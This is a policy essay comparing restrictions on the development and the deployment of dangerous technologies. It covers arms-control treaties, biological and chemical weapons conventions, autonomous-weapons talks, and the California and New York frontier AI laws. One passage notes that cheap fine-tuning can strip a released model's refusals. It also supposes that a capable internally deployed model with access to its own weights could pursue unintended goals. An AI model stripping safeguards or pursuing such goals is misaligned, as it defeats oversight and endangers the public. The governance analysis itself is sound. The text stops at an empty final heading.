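# Restricting the deployment of AI and restricting its development: what arms control, biosecurity and frontier AI rules show

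## The points at which a dangerous technology can be restricted

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous technologies at almost every stage, from the first experiments to use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. Later treaties banned making them. Lawmakers writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must also choose which stage to restrict. Their first policies focused on testing models shortly before release, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

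### Stages from idea to harm

There are six stages between the idea for a dangerous technology and the harm it can do: research, building, testing, possession, fielding or release, and use. Fielding means placing weapons with forces that are ready to use them. The stages correspond roughly as follows for a nuclear weapon, a modified virus and an AI model.

| Stage | Nuclear weapon | Modified virus | AI model |
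|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Weapon physics and bomb design | Choosing a trait to change and a way to change it | Designing the model; collecting and cleaning data |
| Building | Enriching uranium or separating plutonium; making the warhead | Editing or synthesising the genome; growing the virus | Training and fine-tuning |
| Testing | Test explosions and simulations | Infecting cells or animals | Checking for dangerous abilities |
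| Possession | Warheads in storage | Samples in a freezer | Weights on a company's servers |
| Fielding or release | Mounting warheads on missiles or loading them on bombers | Escape or deliberate release | Internal deployment, access through servers, or publication of the weights |
| Use | Detonation | Infection of people | Inference |

Real projects rarely go through these stages in order. Designers revise their work after seeing test results. In gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, a virologist who passes a virus through a series of animals to see whether it comes to spread more easily is building and testing at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six steps, from collecting data to updating a model after release, and notes that they often overlap.

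The most difficult stage also differs between technologies. Much of the effort in building a nuclear bomb goes into obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and years of work. Modifying a virus takes skilled people and a well-equipped laboratory, but nothing on that scale. Building the most capable AI models takes specialised chips in quantities that few organisations can afford.

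### How developers make and release an AI model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with what the user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

A training run is the whole computation that sets a model's weights, which start out as random numbers. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word or part of a word, and the software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Developers call this first and largest round of training pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

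Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It roughly equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The threshold is a proxy for whether a system is a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time), which is harder to measure.

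Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that inference already took up most AI computing, because companies were serving so many people at once. The paper also stressed that an individual copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so an outsider would struggle to tell which computers were running one.

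Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material after pre-training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with the model's weights can also use it to remove those refusals, and CFG put the cost of doing so at as little as 200 dollars. Other people can therefore continue developing an AI model after its release, which has no close parallel in nuclear weapons.

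A company can release a model in more than one way. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The company can then log requests, block some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Published weights "cannot be recalled", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their users can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring them.

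A developer can also use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Staff might have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders generally know little about it.

### Development restrictions and deployment restrictions

A development restriction applies while people are creating a capability, and can cover research, training, production or the inputs to them. Sastry and colleagues give two precedents for controlling inputs: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates certain chemicals and weapons precursors, and the controls on access to nuclear material. A ban on test explosions is also a development restriction, because states test weapons to finish or improve them.

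A deployment restriction applies when somebody releases a finished system, puts it into service or uses it. Ordinary product regulation mostly takes this form. Regulators keep goods that don't meet a specification off the market, or courts hold manufacturers liable for the damage their goods cause. A use ban is a deployment restriction that forbids certain uses but leaves it legal to make and possess the technology.

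Two common rules fall near the boundary between restricting development and restricting deployment. Treaties that forbid making a weapon usually forbid possessing it too, because a ban on production alone would leave existing stocks untouched, so it makes sense to treat the two prohibitions together. Pre-release approval bars a developer from releasing a model until a regulator or licensed evaluator has passed it. Although this involves testing an unreleased model, it is still a deployment restriction, because the developer may train and keep the model without permission.

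The meaning of "deployment" changes from one field to another. In arms control, it means fielding a weapon, whether or not anyone ever uses it. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, gave each side seven years to come down to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 1,550 warheads counted on them (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). A warhead on a missile in its silo counted towards the 1,550, but one in a storage bunker did not.

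In AI law, "deployment" usually means release to outsiders, after which use begins almost at once. California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model to run, change, copy or build into other software. Giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count. The law treats internal deployment separately, requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

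New York changed its position on this question within a year. The version of its frontier AI law that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. It forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Outside the exceptions, these provisions together would have stopped a large developer from running a sufficiently dangerous model even on its own premises.

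Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition of "deploy" and omits the prohibition. Duties to plan, assess and report now cover internal use. Running an unreleased model for a company's own purposes counted as deployment under the December text but does not under the March text.

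### Why the line matters

Some dangerous technologies do little harm until somebody uses them. A warhead under guard in a bunker injures no one unless there is an accident or a theft, so a rule that reliably prevented its use would prevent nearly all of the harm. A virus that spreads easily between people, however, can do harm without anyone deciding to use it, because a technician who does not know he is infected can carry it out of the laboratory and pass it to others.

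AI models share something with both. A set of weights on an idle disk does nothing, but a thief who copies the file has the complete model, and the owner may not notice. CFG point out that a developer could create a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose to study its safety, and decide not to release it, but the model could still leak. They cite Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread beyond the people Meta had intended them for. Sastry and colleagues add that a model could cause harm without being stolen. A model used inside a company may have access to private code and data, including its own weights, and could cause harm from there if it were sufficiently capable and pursued unintended goals.

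A limit on development usually restricts a technology's peaceful uses as well as its harmful ones, whereas a ban on use can target the harmful ones alone. This is a reason to hesitate before moving every rule to an earlier stage. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that the same materials, equipment or knowledge serve both purposes. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel, and the methods that can make a virus more dangerous also help researchers understand epidemics. A training run that teaches a model to find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers.

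### Three tests of a restriction

Whether a restriction works depends not only on the stage at which it applies but also on whether compliance can be verified, how quickly someone could break out of the restriction, and whether the technology can cause harm before its release. These three tests make rules from different fields comparable.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. A restriction is verifiable if a regulator, an inspector or a rival state could find a violation large enough to matter without relying on the violator's word. The checks must also be acceptable to the inspected party, since states and companies will refuse inspections that expose their military or commercial secrets. Inspectors need not catch every small breach, but how much they may miss depends on the stakes. A few undeclared nuclear warheads could matter far more than a few undeclared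 rifles.

Breakout is a move from compliance to the forbidden capability faster than others can detect it and respond. Let *B* be the time that a violator needs, counted from the first forbidden step, *D* the time that others take to notice, and *R* the time they need for a response that makes a difference. A restriction passes if

*B* > *D* + *R*.

Much of *B* depends on what the rule allows people to keep. A state that may hold finished weapons but has promised not to use them might break out in hours, while one that must first build a plant and produce the material needs months or years. An AI company that already holds the weights could defy a ban on publishing them in the time it takes to upload a file. If the rule had stopped the company from training the model, *B* would include the weeks or months of a training run, plus the time needed to get the chips if the company didn't already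 have them.

Harm before release is damage that a technology causes before anyone has fielded it or offered it to the public, whether through accident, theft or use by its own maker. A restriction guards against such harm if it imposes a duty early enough that obeying it would prevent the damage. A duty to report afterwards does not do this on its own, even if the report is useful to others. Senate Bill 53, for example, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state about it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those deadlines can limit further harm, but the first injury has often happened by then.

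A rule whose violations are easy to detect can still leave some dangers unaddressed. A developer cannot publish model weights in secret, so violations of a ban on publishing them are easy to see, but the ban does nothing about a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

### The dispute over AI

Supporters of AI rules disagree about what to restrict. Some would regulate applications, making a hospital, bank or army answer for how it uses a model while leaving developers free to train what they like. Others would limit training itself. CFG, for example, want governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before work on them begins. Many want both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards. Sastry and colleagues expected any regime for frontier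 models to include rules on deployment, but thought these inadequate against the most severe risks without rules on development. The US Congress has not settled the matter. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One Senate draft from that month would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

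## Bans on using weapons and on military uses of AI

Rules that restrict how people use AI but not its development resemble bans on using weapons, an old approach in the laws of war. A use ban does not require a government to close a factory, declare a stockpile or admit inspectors, so states give up little by accepting one in peacetime. Enforcement begins after someone breaks the ban. Investigators must establish what happened and who was responsible, using evidence such as soil samples, wounds, shell fragments or intercepted orders. The victim can then retaliate, a court can prosecute, and other governments can condemn or sanction the offender. These responses come too late for the first victims, so the ban protects people only to the extent that the prospect of a response deters an attack.

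### The Geneva Protocol

An earlier ban on gas, the Hague Declaration of 1899, failed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. It covered projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany told its accusers that the declaration did not mention canisters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past weapons bans, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call Germany's argument technically correct but clearly against the spirit of the rule. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people during the war, less than 1 percent of the dead.

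The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has much broader wording. It covers all poisonous or suffocating gases, however an army delivers them, and similar liquids and devices. A Polish amendment added bacteriological methods. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the text is barely a page long, has been in force since 1928 and had 146 parties by April 2025.

The delegates banned only the use of poison gas, for practical reasons. They had met to negotiate a treaty on the arms trade, and the United States had first proposed restricting exports of the gas. But many of the chemicals also had commercial uses, and the delegates had no good way to separate these from military ones. Countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them with no way to respond to a neighbour that had one. A ban on production would have met that objection, but the conference had no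 mandate to negotiate disarmament. The French delegate René Viviani had argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture.

The Protocol also took the form of a contract, in which the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders concludes that if one belligerent used gas, its victim could reply in kind, and that parties had no obligations under the Protocol to colonies, insurgent groups or states outside it. Many governments made this explicit when they joined, through reservations under which they would cease to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules.

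For governments with reservations, the Geneva Protocol was a promise not to use gas first. The treaty allowed them to keep stocks of gas, and they had a reason to do so, since a threat to retaliate with gas isn't credible without them. The later Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban the weapons themselves in all circumstances, and most states with reservations to the Protocol have since withdrawn them.

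Weapons held for retaliation can harm people even if nobody uses them. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying mustard gas, which the Allies had brought in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed dozens of servicemen and an unknown number of townspeople, although neither side had broken the Geneva Protocol.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

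Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. Armies hardly used gas on the battlefield, even though the war destroyed whole cities. Scharre and Lamberth list the exceptions: Japan used small amounts against China, and there were a few incidents in Poland that may have been unauthorised or accidental. Away from the battlefield, Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

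The pattern of gas use in the war fits fear of retaliation much better than respect for law. If the law had been the main restraint, parties to the Protocol should have behaved better than non-parties. Most major powers ratified it before the war, except the United States and Japan, according to a historical note in *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*. Although neither was bound, the United States did not use gas and Japan did. Japan used it against China, which had no chemical weapons, while the United States was fighting opponents who had them. Germany was a party to the Protocol, and it too used gas only on people who could not retaliate with gas.

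Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because it didn't stop Germany in 1915. Nobody knew then how useful gas would be, both sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany suspected that France might use it first. By 1939 commanders knew that gas would not decide a battle against troops with masks, so an army that started a gas war would suffer retaliation and gain very little. Scharre and Lamberth give the most weight to this knowledge of how little gas could achieve.

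British and American plans in the Second World War show that these governments evidently did not think the Geneva Protocol ruled out using gas. Britain intended to use gas if Germany invaded, even though it was a party to the Protocol and using gas first would have broken it. It would have attacked German-occupied ports, where dockworkers had no protection, rather than the beaches, where it expected explosives to work better. The United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan.

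Still, the treaty probably helped. A rule as simple as "no gas" means the same thing to both sides, whereas a limit on the amount or type of gas would have left each guessing what the other would tolerate. But armies kept gas ready in their depots, so they could have broken the rule almost immediately.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq joined the Protocol in 1931 but began using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. Iran could not at first retaliate with chemical weapons. The Protocol did not provide for inspectors, so the UN Secretary-General sent experts. They confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in Iran, but did not name Iraqi forces as responsible until 1986. Zanders recounts that the Protocol later became the legal basis for a standing UN mechanism to investigate such allegations. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively,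 but UN investigators established only Iraqi use.

Other governments therefore had an official finding of Iraq's violation two years before the war ended. They condemned it, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions, and in March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in Halabja. Better detection would have done little to deter Iraq, because its government had no reason to fear a serious response.

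In August 2013, Bashar al-Assad's forces in Syria killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The Geneva Protocol is a contract between states and does not cover insurgents, although most lawyers now consider its ban customary law that binds everyone. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, but its forces later used chemical weapons again. In response, the United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. Those strikes came after people had died, and they did not threaten Assad's hold on power.

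International prosecution did not enforce the ban either. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made the use of poison gas a war crime, in language taken from the Geneva Protocol. But Syria had not joined the court, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the Syrian war to it.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed declaring laser attacks on people illegal as early as 1986. Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments took little interest because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

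That changed when the weapons were about to go on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. An American rifle-mounted laser, due to be manufactured the same year, could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. At a preparatory meeting in January, the United States had been the only country to oppose a new protocol outright. The Pentagon reversed its position in September, after a critical report from Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress, and the parties adopted the protocol in October.

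The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight, with acuity below 20/200 in both eyes. The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate use, such as attacking optical equipment.

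An earlier draft would have made it illegal to "[produce and] employ" blinding lasers, with the brackets marking words still in dispute. The final version leaves production out, so a state may build and store these weapons but may not transfer them to anyone. The transfer ban applies before a weapon is ever used, because a seller breaks it on delivery. This matters for a weapon small enough to fit on a rifle, which could otherwise spread quickly.

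The ban on blinding lasers has held. Scharre and Lamberth found that no military had fielded them, though many could make them. But armies gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, as well as "dazzlers" that blind a person only temporarily. A violation could also be hard to prove, because an investigator would need to show that the designers of the laser that injured a soldier had intended it to blind permanently. The protocol's success is therefore weak evidence that states would obey a similar ban on a weapon they badly wanted.

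### Which bans held

Scharre and Lamberth count a ban as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some broke it. They explain success by two conditions. First, states must want the ban, which depends on how horrible they find the weapon compared with how useful it is. Second, the ban must be workable, which requires a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed, rules that forces can follow in combat, and some way to see whether others comply. It also helps if only a few countries' agreement is essential.

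| Rule | What it left lawful | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 ban on gas projectiles | Gas from canisters | Collapsed in 1915 |
| 1907 ban on bombing undefended towns | Bombing of defended places | Air forces bombed cities in both world wars |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Making and storing gas | Little battlefield use in the Second World War; extensive use in the Iran-Iraq War |
| 1980 rules on land mines | Mines in marked fields or near military targets | Over 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s |
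| 1995 laser protocol | Making blinding lasers; using dazzlers | No known fielding |

Complete prohibitions generally worked better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For example, a rule that allowed bombing but spared cities was hard to keep, because factories, ports and railway stations stood in or near cities and bombs were too inaccurate to hit only those targets. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. Then German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended.

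The study also found that legal status made little or no difference, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Formal inspections were not always necessary, because each side could sometimes see enough by its own means, such as satellites. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about a weapon's intended effect, as in the laser protocol, because drafters rarely predict the technical details correctly.

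These conclusions need some caution, because a weapon's usefulness and horribleness are easier to judge once the outcome is known. Many of the weapons that states banned completely were also ones they valued least, so low demand may explain some of the success credited to simple wording. The study counts the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines among the successes, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia.

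### The talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser protocol. The convention had 128 parties when they met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

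The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so in practice every party has a veto.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the majority stopped insisting on a protocol and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.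 The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

States could adopt the protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus because its main opponent changed its mind. A similar reversal is less likely on military AI, because armies already use AI to help choose targets and rarely give up a capability they have come to depend on.

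Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without Russian or American consent. Campaigners and friendly governments did this for anti-personnel mines. Only 14 states backed a mine ban under the convention in 1995, but 122 signed a separate treaty two years later. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it would bind the states that did and could still stigmatise the weapons.

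### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China made a narrower commitment to each other in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision, which very few people have the authority to make. It was not a treaty, included no way to check compliance, and did not restrict AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack or recommend a response.

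President Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second commitment is much narrower, because a commander could order an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to machines.

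Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders seem to have agreed on a principle, but they did not publish a definition of a major operation, a standard for human involvement or a way to check either, and they did not limit the development of autonomous weapons.

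### How a state could show that a human decides

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead as one that doesn't, and the only difference may be a single software setting. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even if an inspector read the code, the findings could soon be out of date, because a state can update software across a whole force far faster than it can build missiles. Continuous monitoring might catch such a change, but a rival might also mistake a harmless update on the eve of a conflict for a sign that the state had abandoned the agreement.

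States could instead restrict something visible, such as all small armed drones rather than only autonomous ones. This would be easier to check, but it would also deprive armies of remotely piloted drones that they value. States could also regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, but that would not work for a decision made inside a command post.

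Records could provide some evidence there. A weapon system could log what the operator saw, when the operator approved a strike, and how often operators refused one. If a log showed one person approving 60 strikes in two minutes, the approval was a formality, because two seconds per strike is too little time to examine a target. A state could make later forgery harder by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with a third party when the log is made, and reveal the log only in a dispute. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the file since, but not whether the original entries were true. Armies would also be reluctant to reveal how they choose targets.

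Exercises would test the equipment more directly. Observers could watch a drone while someone jams the radio link to its operator. If the drone goes on to select and attack a new target, it does not need a human decision. If it turns back, observers have learned only that it can operate under human control, since its owner could load different software for a war.

Military doctrine and training show what a state tells its forces to do. An order that names who must approve a strike, backed by enough trained operators to carry it out, is better evidence than a general promise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every target. States can also change doctrine in secret, and forces can abandon it under pressure, particularly if an enemy jams communications or attacks faster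 than people can respond.

All of these methods work best for weapons that operate in the open and in large numbers. They are much less useful for nuclear command, because a state might never carry out the decision in question, and showing a rival how orders reach the forces could help the rival disrupt those orders.

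## Bans on developing, producing and holding weapons

Governments began to restrict the manufacture of weapons half a century after Viviani linked the use of poison gas to its manufacture. Treaties now forbid states to make or keep biological weapons, chemical weapons and, for most countries, nuclear weapons. Others forbid test explosions. These restrictions on development are harder to check than a ban on use. An attack leaves evidence, but outsiders may find no trace of secret peacetime production unless they know where to look and have a right to go there. Negotiators arranged for inspectors to count uranium and plutonium and to visit chemical plants, and for instruments to detect underground explosions, but they provided no way to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

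### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban production of a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states had joined by May 2025. Under Article I, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

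Article I bans germs according to the purpose for which somebody holds them and does not list particular ones. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a company may sell botulinum toxin as a medicine, but neither may make them for a bomb. This wording also covers inventions that nobody foresaw in 1972. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the parties agreed at the first review conference, in 1980, that the ban extended to weapons made with recombinant DNA techniques, which join genes from different organisms.

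A ban that depends on purpose is hard to verify. A tank growing anthrax for a vaccine looks like one growing it for a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge from the quantity, how staff store it and what else is on the site. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention also does not mention research, so a state may study how an enemy might attack with a disease in order to prepare a defence. The first steps of an offensive programme look much like this defensive research.

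The convention created no inspectorate and does not require parties to declare what their laboratories do. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The United States could accept such a weak arrangement because it had already given up the weapons. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that US plants could once produce 650 tons of biological agent a month. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969 and ordered its stocks destroyed.

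Later attempts to add checks have so far failed. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. A new working group has compliance and verification on its agenda, along with six other subjects, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiation left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

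### The Soviet programme

In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention. That year the Soviet leadership issued a top secret edict that prioritised military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for developing biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's main provisions when it signed.

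The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. The programme had stagnated by the end of the 1960s but expanded enormously after 1972. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that the Defence Ministry's own facilities employed perhaps another 15,000. Civilian work never accounted for much more than 15 percent of activity at any Biopreparat site. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make microbes more resistant to antibiotics, and Davis reports that missile warheads containing plague were available before 1985.

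Zilinskas traces the expansion largely to one scientist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology lagged far behind Western biology, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the way to fund it. Former colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", although the remark may be apocryphal. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov faced officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

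They could also appeal to fear of the United States. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told staff in the secret laboratories that American offensive work was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Inspections under the treaty might have made the American threat harder to exaggerate. But they would probably not have changed the minds of the intelligence chiefs, because Zilinskas thinks they had the raw reports and knew the Americans had stopped.

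Western governments learned the scale of the violation from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, and a joint British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites, in secret, in January 1991. A second senior defector, Kanadjan Alibekov, followed in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme. An earlier clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and the treaty gave other states no right to inspect the site. In the breakout formula, *D*, the time that others take to notice, was about 17 years.

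Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it built its biological arsenal, and it too used civilian cover. According to Davis, engineers equipped a factory at al-Hakam, established in 1988, with machinery from places such as vaccine plants. Iraq said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready by the end of 1990.

The Soviet case is the clearest evidence that a development ban without inspection can fail to stop a large state that wants the weapon. The convention may still have had some effect. No government now admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, and a government that wants them must hide the work even from most of its own officials. According to Zilinskas, this is why the Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one.

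### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept the test of purpose and added a way to check compliance. The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Each party must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also open parts of its civilian chemical industry to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

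Inspectors can't visit every factory that handles a dangerous substance, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules.

| Schedule | Civilian use | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Modest | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Plants must declare production above low thresholds, from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year |
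| 3 | Large | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

In a routine inspection, the team compares a plant's equipment and records with what the state has declared, and may take samples to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For any other site, a party can demand a challenge inspection, which the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or close off rooms to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request would be a public accusation, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim to be innocent.

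The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best at eliminating old arsenals. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian or American. Destroying it safely took much longer than the negotiators had planned, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Inspectors verified the destruction.

Inspectors could not verify the destruction of weapons that nobody had declared. Syria's forces carried out chemical attacks after the country had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, and in July 2026 it imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories for allegedly helping to develop that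 poison and the one it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

Novichok agents were not on any schedule in 2018, and the parties added them only in 2019. Making them as weapons was already illegal, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose. The schedules determine what a state must report and where inspectors routinely look, so a chemist who invents a new poison can stay outside the inspection system without escaping the ban. Inspectors also could not expect to find the few grams of nerve agent an assassin needs, whereas an army would need many tonnes, along with factories and shells.

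### Nuclear safeguards

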